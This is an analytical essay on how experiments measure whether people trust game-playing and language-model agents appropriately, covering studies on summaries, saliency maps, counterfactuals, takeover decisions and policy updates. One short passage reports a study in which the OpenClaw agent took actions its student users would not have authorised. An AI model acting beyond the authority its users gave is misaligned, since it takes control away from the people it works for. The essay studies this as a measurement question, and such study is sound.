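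The paper calls its trust rating a "Trust Calibration Task", but it does not compare the ratings with performance. The researchers had measured performance, and the tree earned almost exactly the same reward in the game as the agent it imitated. This shows the tree is a good imitation, but not that either plays well.

Another agent in the same paper took the same action at every step, so its tree was a single instruction. Anyone could predict what that tree would do, but presumably nobody should trust it to play Ms Pacman. Asking participants to rate both trees would have been a simple test of whether their trust depended on capability.

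Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, tested causal graphs with eight experienced strategy-game players. The experts answered all eight prediction questions correctly with a graph of the current situation, and four of eight with a different type of explanation. On average, they rated their confidence in the graphs, and the graphs' predictability and reliability, above 4 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

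These ratings are about the explanation, not the agent's skill. An expert could reasonably trust a graph to show what an agent will do next while thinking the agent plays terribly. In a separate test on a version of the game, the researchers' method predicted the agent's actions with 86 per cent accuracy, so they also had a suitable benchmark for this kind of trust. They could have asked the experts how often they expected the graph to be right.

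The same problem arises with agents that do not use reinforcement learning. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied programs with explicit goals and plans, and found some evidence that people trusted an agent more when it explained why it had done one thing instead of another. In some situations, a full explanation was worse than none. Whether higher trust is an improvement depends on how well the agent works.

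### Comparing trust with measured performance

In the preregistered study *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (May 2026) examined an AI system that classifies pictures of skin lesions. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, the system doesn't make a sequence of decisions, but the study's method of direct comparison could apply to such an agent.

Each of 418 people in the UK saw 15 of the system's assessments, each with a saliency map and a score for how reliable it was likely to be. For each case, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the assessment and how trustworthy it was, and to estimate its accuracy. The most accurate estimators could earn a bonus, so participants had no incentive to give high or low ratings. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the system performed, and one of five introductions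 to the system.

Average trust was 70 out of 100, which did not differ significantly from the system's accuracy on the cases people saw. The researchers compared averages across all five sets, so the match shows low bias but gives little evidence of whether people trusted the system more when it performed better. The maze user who expects 75 per cent everywhere is a similar case.

The set of cases a person saw explained only 6.4 per cent of the variation in trust ratings, compared with an average of 30.6 per cent of the variation in the distance between each rating and a measure of performance. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality. But part of the increase arises because the system's true accuracy differed between the sets. Even if everybody had given a rating of 70, the distance between that rating and the true accuracy would have differed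 too. The 6.4 per cent is better evidence of how much people responded to what they saw.

A general questionnaire was even less sensitive. After the 15 cases, participants completed a 30-item scale of trust in AI, and the set of assessments they had seen explained 0.2 per cent of the variation in their scores. Five background measures explained about 16 per cent, and the only significant one was a person's general tendency to trust AI, which the researchers had measured before introducing the system. The scores evidently depended more on the participants than on the quality of the assessments.

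The introductions had a small and somewhat surprising effect. One of them showed that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the system's assessment. People who saw this warning rated their trust at about 73 on average, compared with 67 for those who received the least information. Perhaps openness about the system's limits made it seem more trustworthy. Without a benchmark, researchers could easily present the increase as a success or a failure, depending on what they had hoped for.

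Calibration did not appear to improve with experience. This is weak evidence about learning, because participants never found out which assessments were correct, and the researchers' models of calibration over time did not produce reliable results. People watching a game agent often get better feedback, since they can see Pacman get caught.

Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were almost interchangeable, with correlations between .87 and .93. Studies of agents may therefore do better to ask a plainer question, such as how many out of 100 crowded mazes the agent will finish, and then run the agent on many such mazes to find the answer. A HIGHLIGHTS summary is not a typical sample of an agent's play, so researchers who use one should also compare users' answers with the agent's success rate in the clips.

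## Testing trust by asking who should act

Researchers can ask people to decide who should act instead of asking them to rate their trust. In Huber and colleagues' agent comparison task, people chose between two agents. In other studies, people say whether they would leave an agent in control at a particular moment or would rather play themselves. Such a decision has a right answer, unlike a trust rating. If a bonus depends on the decision, participants have a reason to look carefully and answer honestly.

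Someone can choose the better agent and still trust both agents too much. Suppose agent A finishes 55 per cent of its mazes and agent B finishes 20 per cent. Someone who believes the agents finish 99 and 98 per cent will choose A and collect the bonus, despite overtrusting A by 44 points and B by 78. The table compares this person with two others, assuming that all three would finish 70 per cent of the mazes on their own.

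| User | Believes A finishes | Believes B finishes | Chooses A or B? | Chooses A or oneself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrusting | 99% | 98% | A (right) | A (wrong) |
| Nearly accurate | 60% | 25% | A (right) | Oneself (right) |
| Mistaken about the order | 40% | 45% | B (wrong) | Oneself (right) |

The third user fails the comparison even though their beliefs are much closer to the truth than the first user's. Choosing between two agents tests whether people rank them correctly, which requires some resolution but no particular level of trust. Choosing between an agent and oneself tests the level of trust, but only whether it is above or below the person's own ability. If the overtrusting user could finish only 40 per cent of mazes alone, they would be right to hand over to A, and their choice would not reveal the overtrust. Questions about particular states test specificity, or whether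 people know where the agent does well and badly.

### Picking the better of two agents

Amir and Amir used the comparison task to test their HIGHLIGHTS summaries. They trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, so they knew in advance which agents were better.

| Pair (games of training) | Average scores | Lead of the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 400 | 2,262 and 2,732 | 21% |
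| 400 and 2,000 | 2,732 and 3,826 | 40% |
| 200 and 2,000 | 2,262 and 3,826 | 69% |

In the first experiment, 40 people judged each pair three times, once with HIGHLIGHTS summaries, once with clips sampled at random, and once with clips from the start of play. Each correct choice added 10 cents to a base payment of $1.50.

The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips. A person with an even chance of being right with the opening clips would be right 92 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were also 2.4 times as high as with random clips, which would raise an even chance to 70 per cent. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the middle pair. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the gap between the weakest and the best was clear even in random clips.

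The opening clips misled people most about the pair of agents that should have been easiest to compare. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, and one participant thought it had made "some risky turns which will end his play". A viewer who watches only the first few minutes could make the same mistake.

In the second experiment, 48 people also saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries, which avoid near-identical moments. When participants chose between the two weaker agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with these summaries as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. There was no significant difference for the other pairs. Participants' explanations suggest that it helped to see a ghost catch the weakest agent in its HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary, while the next agent's summary showed it eating ghosts. But every agent gets caught sometimes, and the same reasoning would have led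 to the wrong choice if the clips had happened to show the other agent's capture instead. Amir and Amir therefore recommend telling viewers how likely the situations in a summary are. With only three agents, it is hard to know how often HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would find such a helpful moment.

The flat bonus also penalizes small and large mistakes equally. Choosing the worse agent would mean about 470 fewer points a game in the closest pair and 1,560 fewer in the widest, but participants lost 10 cents either way.

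A comparison can also test whether people recognise which agent would cope if conditions changed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, researchers trained two agents to play Breakout by imitating an expert agent, and added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen. One agent's hints revealed the expert's most likely move, so it could succeed just by following the hints. The control agent's hints were random, so it had to learn from the game itself. Both played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching.

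Thirty-one students watched videos of the two agents, first without saliency maps and then with them, and were asked which agent had the more robust strategy. Their answers, converted from percentages, are below.

| Answer | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent | 11 | 18 |
| The agent that copied hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

Without the maps, "can't tell" was the most sensible answer, but only five people gave it. With the maps, 21 people recognised that the first agent relied mainly on the hints. At least three of them still did not choose the control agent, so spotting the flaw did not always change their judgement about robustness.

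The evidence for the maps is only suggestive. Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so a second look may explain some of the change. The students also answered only a survey question and did not have to rely on either agent. The right choice would depend on where the agent was going to play, because there is little reason to prefer the control agent unless the game's hints will be removed.

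### Deciding when to take over

People who supervise an agent also have to decide when to step in. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked people in which situations they would take control. Their method first shows users the agent's critical states, where it matters a great deal which action the agent takes. One way to find them resembles HIGHLIGHTS, but compares the best action with the average of all the actions:

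(highest Q-value in state s) − (average Q-value in state s) > t

Here t is a threshold that the researchers choose. With the invented Q-values used earlier to illustrate HIGHLIGHTS, the difference is 3.25 for the quiet crossroads and 107.5 for the one with a ghost nearby.

Users can then compare the agent's critical states with the ones they consider critical. If a situation isn't critical, it makes little difference who is in control. If it is critical and the user has seen the agent handle similar situations correctly, the user should let the agent act. If the user thinks a situation is critical but the agent's critical states include nothing like it, the agent may not have learned that its choice matters there, and the user should take over.

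In their first experiment, Huang and colleagues assembled sets of Pong states by hand and gave six groups, 72 people in all, different information about an agent. One group saw a correct set. Another saw a set with a critical state missing, two saw sets that included a state that wasn't critical, and one saw the paddle move the wrong way. The last group saw no states and only read that the agent wins 95 per cent of the time. Participants then said whether they would take control in each of six states. They had generally agreed that two of these states were critical.

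Most of the takeovers were in those two states. But almost half of the people who had seen the agent act correctly in similar states still wanted to take over. They may have trusted the agent too little, but there was also no penalty for taking over. Anyone who felt sure of hitting the ball could choose to take over without thinking the agent would miss. A small penalty for each takeover would help separate distrust from caution.

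People who had seen the paddle move the wrong way took over more often than those who had seen the correct set, both in one of the critical states (p = .05) and in a state that was barely critical (p < .01). A single visible mistake apparently lowered their trust in general, not just in similar situations. Leaving out a critical state had a much weaker effect. To react to that, viewers must notice the omission and work out what the agent will do in the missing state, which is harder than spotting a wrong move. The groups had only about 12 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

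The second experiment used two trained driving agents and 60 people. The better agent crashed once every 700 time steps on average, and the worse one once every 640. Some crashes were unavoidable, but the worse agent also failed in a few simple situations that the better one could handle. Participants saw both agents in ten critical states, in random states, or in a minute of continuous driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

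Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse agent than from the better one (p = .001). They also rated the worse agent as less trustworthy, but the evidence for this difference was weak (p = .1). Asking about control may therefore be more sensitive than asking about trust, although each person also answered the control question for many more situations.

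This result concerns whether participants could tell two agents apart. Huang and colleagues pooled the seven critical situations in their main analysis, so that analysis does not show whether participants took over in the specific situations where the worse agent failed. People who had seen critical states were also more willing than the other groups to leave either agent in control, including the worse one.

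Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, asked more directly where agents needed help. They used Frogger, a game in which a frog dodges cars to cross a road and then jumps on logs to cross a river. One agent played well. They gave another too long a view of the traffic, which made it overcautious, and trained a third with such a large penalty for falling in the river that it never got across.

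| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The lives lost are totals over 2,000 games. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of 11 types of summary, and each summary showed all three agents side by side. The researchers called the agents "players" in the instructions so that participants would take them for humans. Participants marked the parts of the game where each player needed practice. They also rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

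No type of summary gave an accurate impression of every agent. Summaries of only the low points made all three agents seem to fail about equally. Summaries that mixed common and rare situations did better overall, but a summary with one clip of every kind did poorly, perhaps because it confused people.

The best summary also depended on the question. Sequeira and Gervasio measured how much participants' view of the agents' relative ability differed from the agents' actual performance, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. With clips of common situations, the difference was 0.00 for reaching advanced levels but 0.73 for needing help. With clips of rare situations, it was 0.92 for advanced levels and 0.03 for help. A summary that helps people choose an agent may therefore be a poor guide to supervising it.

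The answer key for "needs practice" also had a problem. It counted the lives an agent lost in each part of the game, and the Fear-water agent lost none in the river because it avoided going in. Sequeira and Gervasio write that jumping onto the logs was this agent's greatest difficulty, yet a participant who marked the river would have disagreed with the key. This may partly explain why divergence on this question was high for the Fear-water agent with every type of summary (0.44 to 0.80).

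### Judging an agent after an update

People who have learned how far to trust an agent may have to relearn it when the agent changes. They are especially at risk of trusting it too much if they corrected it themselves, because they may assume their corrections improved it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people could tell when an update had made an agent worse.

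The agent moved around a small grid collecting coloured balls. A blue ball earned 4 points and a green one 2, while a red ball cost 2 points, stepping in lava cost 3, and every step cost 0.1. The researchers recruited 308 people and analysed 280, leaving out those who failed an attention check or gave no relevant corrections. After a tutorial, a quiz and three practice games, each participant went through five rounds:

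1. They watched the agent play on one board.
2. They went back over the game and, wherever they disagreed with a move, entered the one they preferred.
3. The software searched a set of agents that the researchers had trained on different rewards, and selected the one that agreed with the most corrections so far.
4. In three of the four groups, participants saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep.

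The new agent had not learned from the corrections, but participants faced the same problem as they would with one that had. An agent can match every correction on one board and still be worse on others. It might collect a ball the old agent missed but move carelessly around lava. Solomon and colleagues warned participants that updates could make the agent worse, and scored each agent on 18 boards. The groups differed in how they learned about an update.

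| Group | People | What happened after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | They read a notice, and the new agent automatically replaced the old one |
| Same | 62 | They saw both agents on the board they had just corrected |
| Random | 76 | They saw both agents on a board drawn at random from the 18 |
| Salient-contrast | 73 | They saw both agents on a board where their scores differed most |

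The Salient-contrast group most often ended up with the agent that scored higher on average across the 18 boards (p = .003 against Same, p < .0001 against Random and Control). The Control group had no choice, so its result reflects only how often updates helped, which was 65 per cent of the time across all boards and 74 per cent on the board that the participant had corrected.

The difference was largest for harmful updates. The Salient-contrast group correctly rejected 72.7 per cent of them, compared with 42.0 per cent for the Same group (p = .0002). The published test statistic is consistent with counts of 56 out of 77 and 29 out of 69, respectively. The Same group, who watched the agents on the familiar board, did no better than chance and accepted most of the harmful updates. For helpful updates, the Salient-contrast group had only a slight advantage.

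The Same group did best when Solomon and colleagues scored the choices only by performance on the corrected board, so its members were not simply careless. Among helpful updates, they chose correctly 89.8 per cent of the time, against 77.7 per cent for the Salient-contrast group (p = .004). They had good evidence about one board and relied on it too much when judging the agent as a whole.

This is fairly strong evidence that the choice of demonstration affects whether people catch a harmful update. The size of the benefit is less certain because the groups did not judge the same updates. Each decision determined which agent a participant corrected next, and so which updates they saw later.

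The method may also be hard to use outside an experiment. To find the board with the biggest difference in scores, the software needs to know the scoring rule and how both agents perform on the candidate boards. With that information, it could just display which agent has the higher average score. Side-by-side videos would be more useful when people care about something the score leaves out, but the board with the biggest difference in scores may not show the difference that matters to them.

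Showing participants the board where two agents' scores differ most can also mislead them about which agent is better. Suppose a new agent scores 1 point more than the old one on each of 17 boards and 10 points less on the eighteenth. The new agent is 7 points better in total, but if the software selects the board with the biggest difference in either direction, participants will see only the board where the new agent does worse.

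### Choosing between the agent and oneself

After the five rounds, participants in the same study chose whether they or their final agent would play the next game. Their bonus was proportional to the score, so a bad choice cost more when the gap in ability was larger.

The Salient-contrast group handed over to the agent most often. The difference was significant against the Random group (p = .02) but not against Same (p = .068) or Control (p = .078). The tests were one-sided, meaning they looked for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values about twice as high.

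More delegation is not necessarily better, but the Salient-contrast group also had better final agents, which scored 9.77 points on average, compared with 9.02 for Random and 8.11 for Control. Within this group, people who delegated had better agents than people who didn't (p = .006), a pattern Solomon and colleagues did not find in the other groups. This pattern is better evidence of appropriate trust than the overall rate of delegation, because it links each person's choice to the quality of their agent.

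The analysis still does not show how many people chose correctly, because it compared the agents' scores with one another and not with each person's own score. Someone who averages 12 points is right to keep playing if their agent averages 10. Participants generally thought they played better than their agents. On a scale where 4 meant equal skill, the Salient-contrast group rated its agents 3.64 on average and the Same group 3.13. Having everyone play a set of test boards would show whether they were right. Some people may also have kept control because they enjoyed the game, rather than because they distrusted the agent.

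### Delegating to language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, which can now carry out whole tasks such as writing a program. Research on when people delegate to these systems is growing quickly. Two experiments from 2026 add something the game studies lack.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) recorded people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy as well as their choices. Recording beliefs would identify the person who believes that two agents succeed 99 and 98 per cent of the time. In the experiment, 240 people checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten problems of each kind. For every problem, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, and good performance earned a bonus. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how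 likely the AI was to get the next problem right.

The researchers had scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 30 per cent of the grammar problems, 60 per cent of the trips and 90 per cent of the picture questions. The experiment therefore concerns how people learn about an AI's accuracy, and not how they respond to a working agent. But the fixed rates let the researchers compare each change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule recommends:

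Change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ is how firmly the person held their initial belief. To estimate n₀, the researchers asked people beforehand how one right or wrong answer would change their belief. Suppose someone starts at 60 per cent with an n₀ of 4, and the AI's first answer is wrong. Their belief should change by (0 − 60) / 5 = −12 points, to 48 per cent. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave this person at 54 per cent.

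People also carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Those who trusted it 10 points more at the end of one task started the next trusting it about 3 to 4 points more. Since people chose the AI mainly based on how accurate they thought it was, seeing it do well on picture questions could lead them to hand it too many grammar problems.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. This seems too strict, because success at one task can be evidence that a system is good in general. Carrying over a belief was unhelpful in their study because they had set very different accuracy rates for the three tasks.

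Participants in that experiment found out immediately whether the AI was right, but users of a coding agent often do not. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with an agent whose code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a silent defect, one that the automatic checks did not catch. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

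Similarly, people in the Pong study reacted strongly to a wrong move and much less to a missing critical state. In both cases, a user who waits for a visible mistake will trust the agent too much wherever its mistakes are hard to see. A good record can make this worse. In interviews before the coding experiment, one regular user of AI told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

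Users may also object to how an agent succeeds. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports a study in which 20 university students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The students were dissatisfied because the agent did things they would not have authorised, not because it made errors. A bonus for the right result would not measure this part of trust, because an agent can complete a task correctly and still exceed the authority its user meant to give it.

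## The Pacman experiments that measured understanding and trust together

Two experiments with Pacman agents tested both understanding and trust in the same people. If understanding an agent helps people decide when to rely on it, an explanation that helps them describe the agent better should also improve those decisions. In an experiment on strategy summaries and saliency maps, better-chosen clips improved both. In a later experiment on counterfactual explanations, participants' understanding scores doubled, but their decisions were no better than those of people who saw no explanation.

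### Three agents and two kinds of clip

Huber and colleagues trained three agents for five million steps each, using different reward functions. The Regular agent's reward was the increase in the game score. The Power pill agent received points only for eating power pills. The Fear-ghosts agent received the same reward as the Regular agent but lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

The researchers then recorded 10,000 steps of each agent's play. They took all their clips from these recordings and used the agents' average scores in the recordings to determine the right answers in the agent comparison task.

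The 133 participants formed four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups watched important moments that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected. The other two watched likely moments, which the researchers sampled at random from the recordings, so common situations appeared most often. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps as green highlighting on the video. A random sample can be unusually good or bad by chance, so the researchers made ten versions of the likely-moment summaries. Everyone who watched important moments apparently saw the same five clips of each agent, so those groups' results depend more on the particular clips.

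Huber and colleagues expected both the important moments and the maps to help. They thought the choice of clips would matter more for comparing agents, because clips show how well an agent plays. They expected the maps to matter more for describing an agent's strategy, because maps show which information it uses.

### Scoring the accounts

In the retrospection task, participants described each agent's strategy and ticked up to three of six objects. Two of the researchers who had trained the agents wrote the answer key before the study began. Participants earned one point for ticking an object connected with the agent's goal and one for ticking Pacman, because all three agents relied on Pacman's position. They lost half a point for an object that brought the agent reward but was not its focus, and a full point for an object unrelated to its reward. Anyone who ticked more than three objects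 scored zero for that agent. For the Power pill agent, a participant who ticked power pills, Pacman and ghosts would score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

Three random ticks would average −1 for the Power pill agent. But a person who ticked only Pacman for every agent, without understanding any of them, would have finished with 3 points, more than the average in any of the four groups.

A coder from outside the research team found 67 different ideas in the written descriptions, and the researchers merged these into 16 categories. For each agent, they scored each category as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1).

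One participant wrote that the agent mainly avoided ghosts while eating normal pills. The participant had seen it eat a power pill but not hunt the ghosts afterwards. The coder recorded three ideas: the agent prioritises normal pills, avoids ghosts and does not care about blue ghosts. Huber and colleagues do not say which agent this participant was describing, but the table shows how the answer would score for each agent. Their key lists only the positive and neutral categories, so the table counts all others as negative.

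| Idea in the answer | Power pill agent | Regular agent | Fear-ghosts agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats normal pills | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids ghosts | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Ignores blue ghosts | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Deducting a point for writing that the Regular agent avoids ghosts is debatable, because agents trained on the game score do learn to avoid them. A participant who saw the Regular agent dodge a ghost would lose a point for reporting it. The deduction makes sense for testing whether people can tell the agents apart, but less sense for testing whether a description is true.

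Some statements also earned a point for all three agents. A participant who wrote for each agent that it "focuses on the area around Pacman and ignores cherries" would have scored six points. The highest group average the researchers report is 2.13.

### What improved and what did not

In the comparison task, participants chose one agent from each of the three pairs, so someone who guessed would average 1.5 correct answers out of 3. The table shows averages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

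| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score | Correct choices (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely moments | No | 1.50 (0.92 to 2.06) | 1.63 (1.34 to 1.91) |
| Likely moments | Yes | 0.73 (0.13 to 1.31) | 1.95 (1.62 to 2.25) |
| Important moments | No | 2.50 (1.89 to 3.03) | 2.10 (1.83 to 2.33) |
| Important moments | Yes | 2.55 (2.02 to 3.06) | 2.13 (1.80 to 2.46) |

Among people who saw no maps, important moments raised the object score by one point (p = .008) and the share of correct choices from 54 to 70 per cent (p = .014). The interval for the likely-moment group includes 1.5, so its members may have done no better than guessing. Among people who saw maps, important moments greatly improved the object score (p < .001) but did not significantly improve the choices (p = .18).

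People who watched clips of important moments were also more likely to identify the agent's particular goal, both in the boxes they ticked and in their written descriptions. One participant wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!" This is good evidence that the choice of clips affects what people learn about an agent, though it comes from only three agents in one game.

Saliency maps did not significantly improve any of these scores. When Huber and colleagues added them to important moments, the object score barely changed. The average score for the written descriptions rose from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = .088), mainly because participants wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pacman. The maps coloured that area green, and the statement earned a point for every agent, so participants could gain the point by describing the highlighting. They may still have learned something true, since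 people without maps seldom recognised that the agents relied on this area.

With likely moments, the maps seem to have done harm, as the object score fell from 1.50 to 0.73. The researchers tested only for an improvement (p = .965), but a test for harm would have given a p-value of about .035. If anything, the maps made people more likely to tick Pacman, so people must have lost the points on other objects. Perhaps the highlighting drew their attention to whatever was near Pacman.

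The maps may have failed because people did not use them. Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave in the retrospection task mentioned the highlighting, and even fewer did in the comparison task. In a shorter account of the experiment, Huber and colleagues suggest that a moving overlay is harder to follow than a still one. They also note that viewers have to work out how a highlighted area affects the agent's long-term plan, whereas someone looking at a map for an image classifier only has to recognise the highlighted object. People who had studied AI or done research in it chose better with maps than without, but each group had only four or five such people.

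The results for the likely-moment group with maps are hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding drives trust. This group had the lowest object score of the four, yet it made more correct choices than the group that watched the same clips without maps (1.95 against 1.63). The difference in correct choices was not quite significant (p = .062), so it is weak evidence.

### The counterfactual experiment

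Huber's doctoral dissertation, *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), presents this experiment as the first of three. In the second, Septon and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with reward bars and tested only understanding. The third, *GANterfactual-RL*, used counterfactual explanations and tested both understanding and trust.

*GANterfactual-RL* illustrates the idea with a Pacman agent that takes a detour to a pill. A viewer cannot tell whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has failed to find the shortest path. If the agent takes the short route in an altered picture without the ghost, that suggests it was avoiding the ghost.

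The researchers again trained three agents on different rewards. They let each one play 50 games and measured its average score and how long it survived.

| Agent | Reward in training | Average score | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | The rise in the game score | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power pill | Points only for eating power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-ghost | 1 point for every step without being caught | 944 | 6,490 |

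For each agent, all participants saw still pictures of five important moments, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with the agent's move written above each picture. The control group saw nothing else. The other two groups had a slider under each picture that gradually turned it into an altered version, in which the agent was supposed to choose a different move. An older method produced the alterations for one of these groups, and the researchers' new method produced them for the other. After exclusions, the control group had 30 people, the older-method group had 28 and the new-method group had 23.

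Participants described each agent and ticked up to two objects as most important to its strategy. They earned a point only if they ticked the one object the agent focused on, such as power pills for the Power pill agent, and nothing else except Pacman. This scoring was stricter than before, when a person could score by ticking Pacman alone.

| Group | Average understanding score (out of 3) |
|---|---|
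| No explanation | 0.80 |
| Older method | 1.18 |
| New method | 1.65 |

The new-method group scored significantly higher than both the control group (p = .001) and the older-method group (p = .038). Someone who ticked one object at random for each agent would average 0.5, and someone who ticked two would average 0.2. Even the best group identified the right object only slightly more than half the time.

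The altered pictures were surprisingly helpful. When the researchers showed them to the Pacman agents, those from the new method produced the intended move only 46 to 59 per cent of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 20 to 28 per cent for the older method. Participants who saw the older method's pictures still scored higher than the control group, although the researchers had expected those pictures to mislead them. They may have taken a useful hint from which objects changed, even when the change would not have altered the agent's move.

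For each pair of agents in the trust test, participants chose which one should play for them if they wanted the most points and which one if they wanted to survive longest. This improved on the earlier comparison task, because the better agent can depend on the goal. The researchers dropped one of the six resulting questions, which asked whether the Blue-ghost or Power pill agent survives longer, because the two are almost equal on that measure. Participants earned five cents for each correct choice. They could again see the same pictures and explanations, along with their own descriptions of the agents, so they did not have to rely on memory.

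The groups did not differ significantly (p = .852 for the new-method group versus the control group). The researchers had tested only for an improvement, so a value this far above .5 means the new-method group chose slightly worse than the control group.

The counterfactual experiment is a cleaner test of whether understanding leads to better choices, because everyone saw the same moments and only the explanations differed. In the earlier saliency-map experiment, the groups that did best on both tests had also watched different clips from the other groups. If the important moments showed one agent eating several ghosts in a row and another getting caught, a viewer could pick the first agent without understanding either one's strategy. The clips may therefore have improved descriptions and choices separately. In the counterfactual experiment, understanding improved but choices did not, which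 suggests that people in the saliency-map experiment chose better mainly because they could see more clearly how well the agents played.

### Why understanding might be expected to improve trust

Huber's dissertation opens with a story about a new car that read traffic signs and adjusted its speed. On one drive it slowed down far more than necessary. Huber and his father could not tell whether it had misread a sign, its cruise control had malfunctioned, or it had correctly read a sign they had missed. For the rest of the journey, they watched how it reacted to each sign, with Huber's father ready to brake.

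If they had known the cause, they could have predicted when the car would do this again and relied on it the rest of the time. The same reasoning makes it natural to expect that people who can describe an agent will trust it appropriately. It depends on three premises:

1. A person's account of the agent reflects their mental model of it.
2. A correct mental model gives them correct expectations of how well the agent will perform.
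3. Those expectations determine whether they rely on it.

If any of these is false, a better account need not lead to a better choice.

### Does an account reflect the mental model?

The two experiments only partly support this premise, because people with different mental models could give the same answer. In the saliency-map experiment, many participants who saw no maps ticked Pacman, but their descriptions did not identify it as the agent's main source of information. Huber and colleagues therefore think they ticked it mostly because Pacman is important to a human player. These participants earned the same point as someone who had understood that Pacman was the agent's main source of information.

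The counterfactual experiment has a similar problem. For the Fear-ghost agent, participants who ticked "ghosts" earned the point whether they thought the agent ran away from ghosts or chased them. Their written descriptions could have shown which they believed, but the researchers reported scores only for the ticks. Some of the rise from 0.80 to 1.65 may therefore come from people who learned which object mattered but not how the agent responded to it. Knowing only which object mattered would be of little use in choosing an agent.

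Still, a person who ticks power pills for one agent and ghosts for another has noticed a real difference between them. At least some of the improvement probably came from people who had learned something about how the agents behave.

### Does knowing the strategy show how well the agent plays?

This is probably the weakest premise, and the researchers' own explanation of their result gives reason to doubt it. They suggest that participants understood the strategies but did not know enough about Pacman to judge which was better for each purpose. The Fear-ghost agent survived about nine times as long as the Blue-ghost agent but scored less than half as much, because it did not pursue the large rewards for eating blue ghosts. This contradicts the common assumption that an agent that survives longer will collect more points.

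The table shows how a participant would answer if they identified all three agents' goals correctly but believed that longer survival means more points.

| Goal | Agents | Right choice | This participant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Blue-ghost or Power pill | Blue-ghost | Could be either |
| Points | Blue-ghost or Fear-ghost | Blue-ghost | Fear-ghost (wrong) |
| Points | Power pill or Fear-ghost | Power pill | Fear-ghost (wrong) |
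| Survival | Blue-ghost or Fear-ghost | Fear-ghost | Fear-ghost (right) |
| Survival | Power pill or Fear-ghost | Fear-ghost | Fear-ghost (right) |

This participant would get two or three of the five choices right. A person who understood nothing and guessed would average 2.5. One mistaken belief about the game is therefore enough to reduce the score of someone who perfectly understands the agents' goals to the level of guessing.

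Separate results for the two kinds of question would test this explanation. If it is correct, the new-method group should have done better than the control group on survival and no better, or even worse, on points. The researchers reported only the total score out of five, which could hide this difference.

Better knowledge of the rules would not solve the whole problem. Participants had played the game and passed a quiz on it, but they could know that blue ghosts are valuable without knowing how often a particular agent catches one. A description of an agent's goal leaves out its skill and may also leave out what it achieves by accident. The Power pill agent earned no reward in training for eating ordinary pills or ghosts, yet its game score was 73 per cent of the Blue-ghost agent's, which would be very difficult to work out from its goal.

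People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct observation. In pilot tests for the saliency-map experiment, an agent that had not yet learned which information was important spread its attention widely across the screen. Some participants noticed this and concluded that the agent was good, because it seemed to be considering more information.

Researchers could test this premise by telling participants each agent's goal and then asking them to choose an agent. If people given a correct account still choose badly, improving people's accounts would not be enough, and they would also need evidence of performance, such as the agents' typical scores.

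### Do expectations determine reliance?

Neither experiment can test this, because participants never said how many points they expected an agent to score or how long they expected it to survive. The premise is plausible in these tasks, because a person who wants the bonus has good reason to choose the agent they expect to do best. In the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people chose an AI mainly according to how accurate they thought it was.

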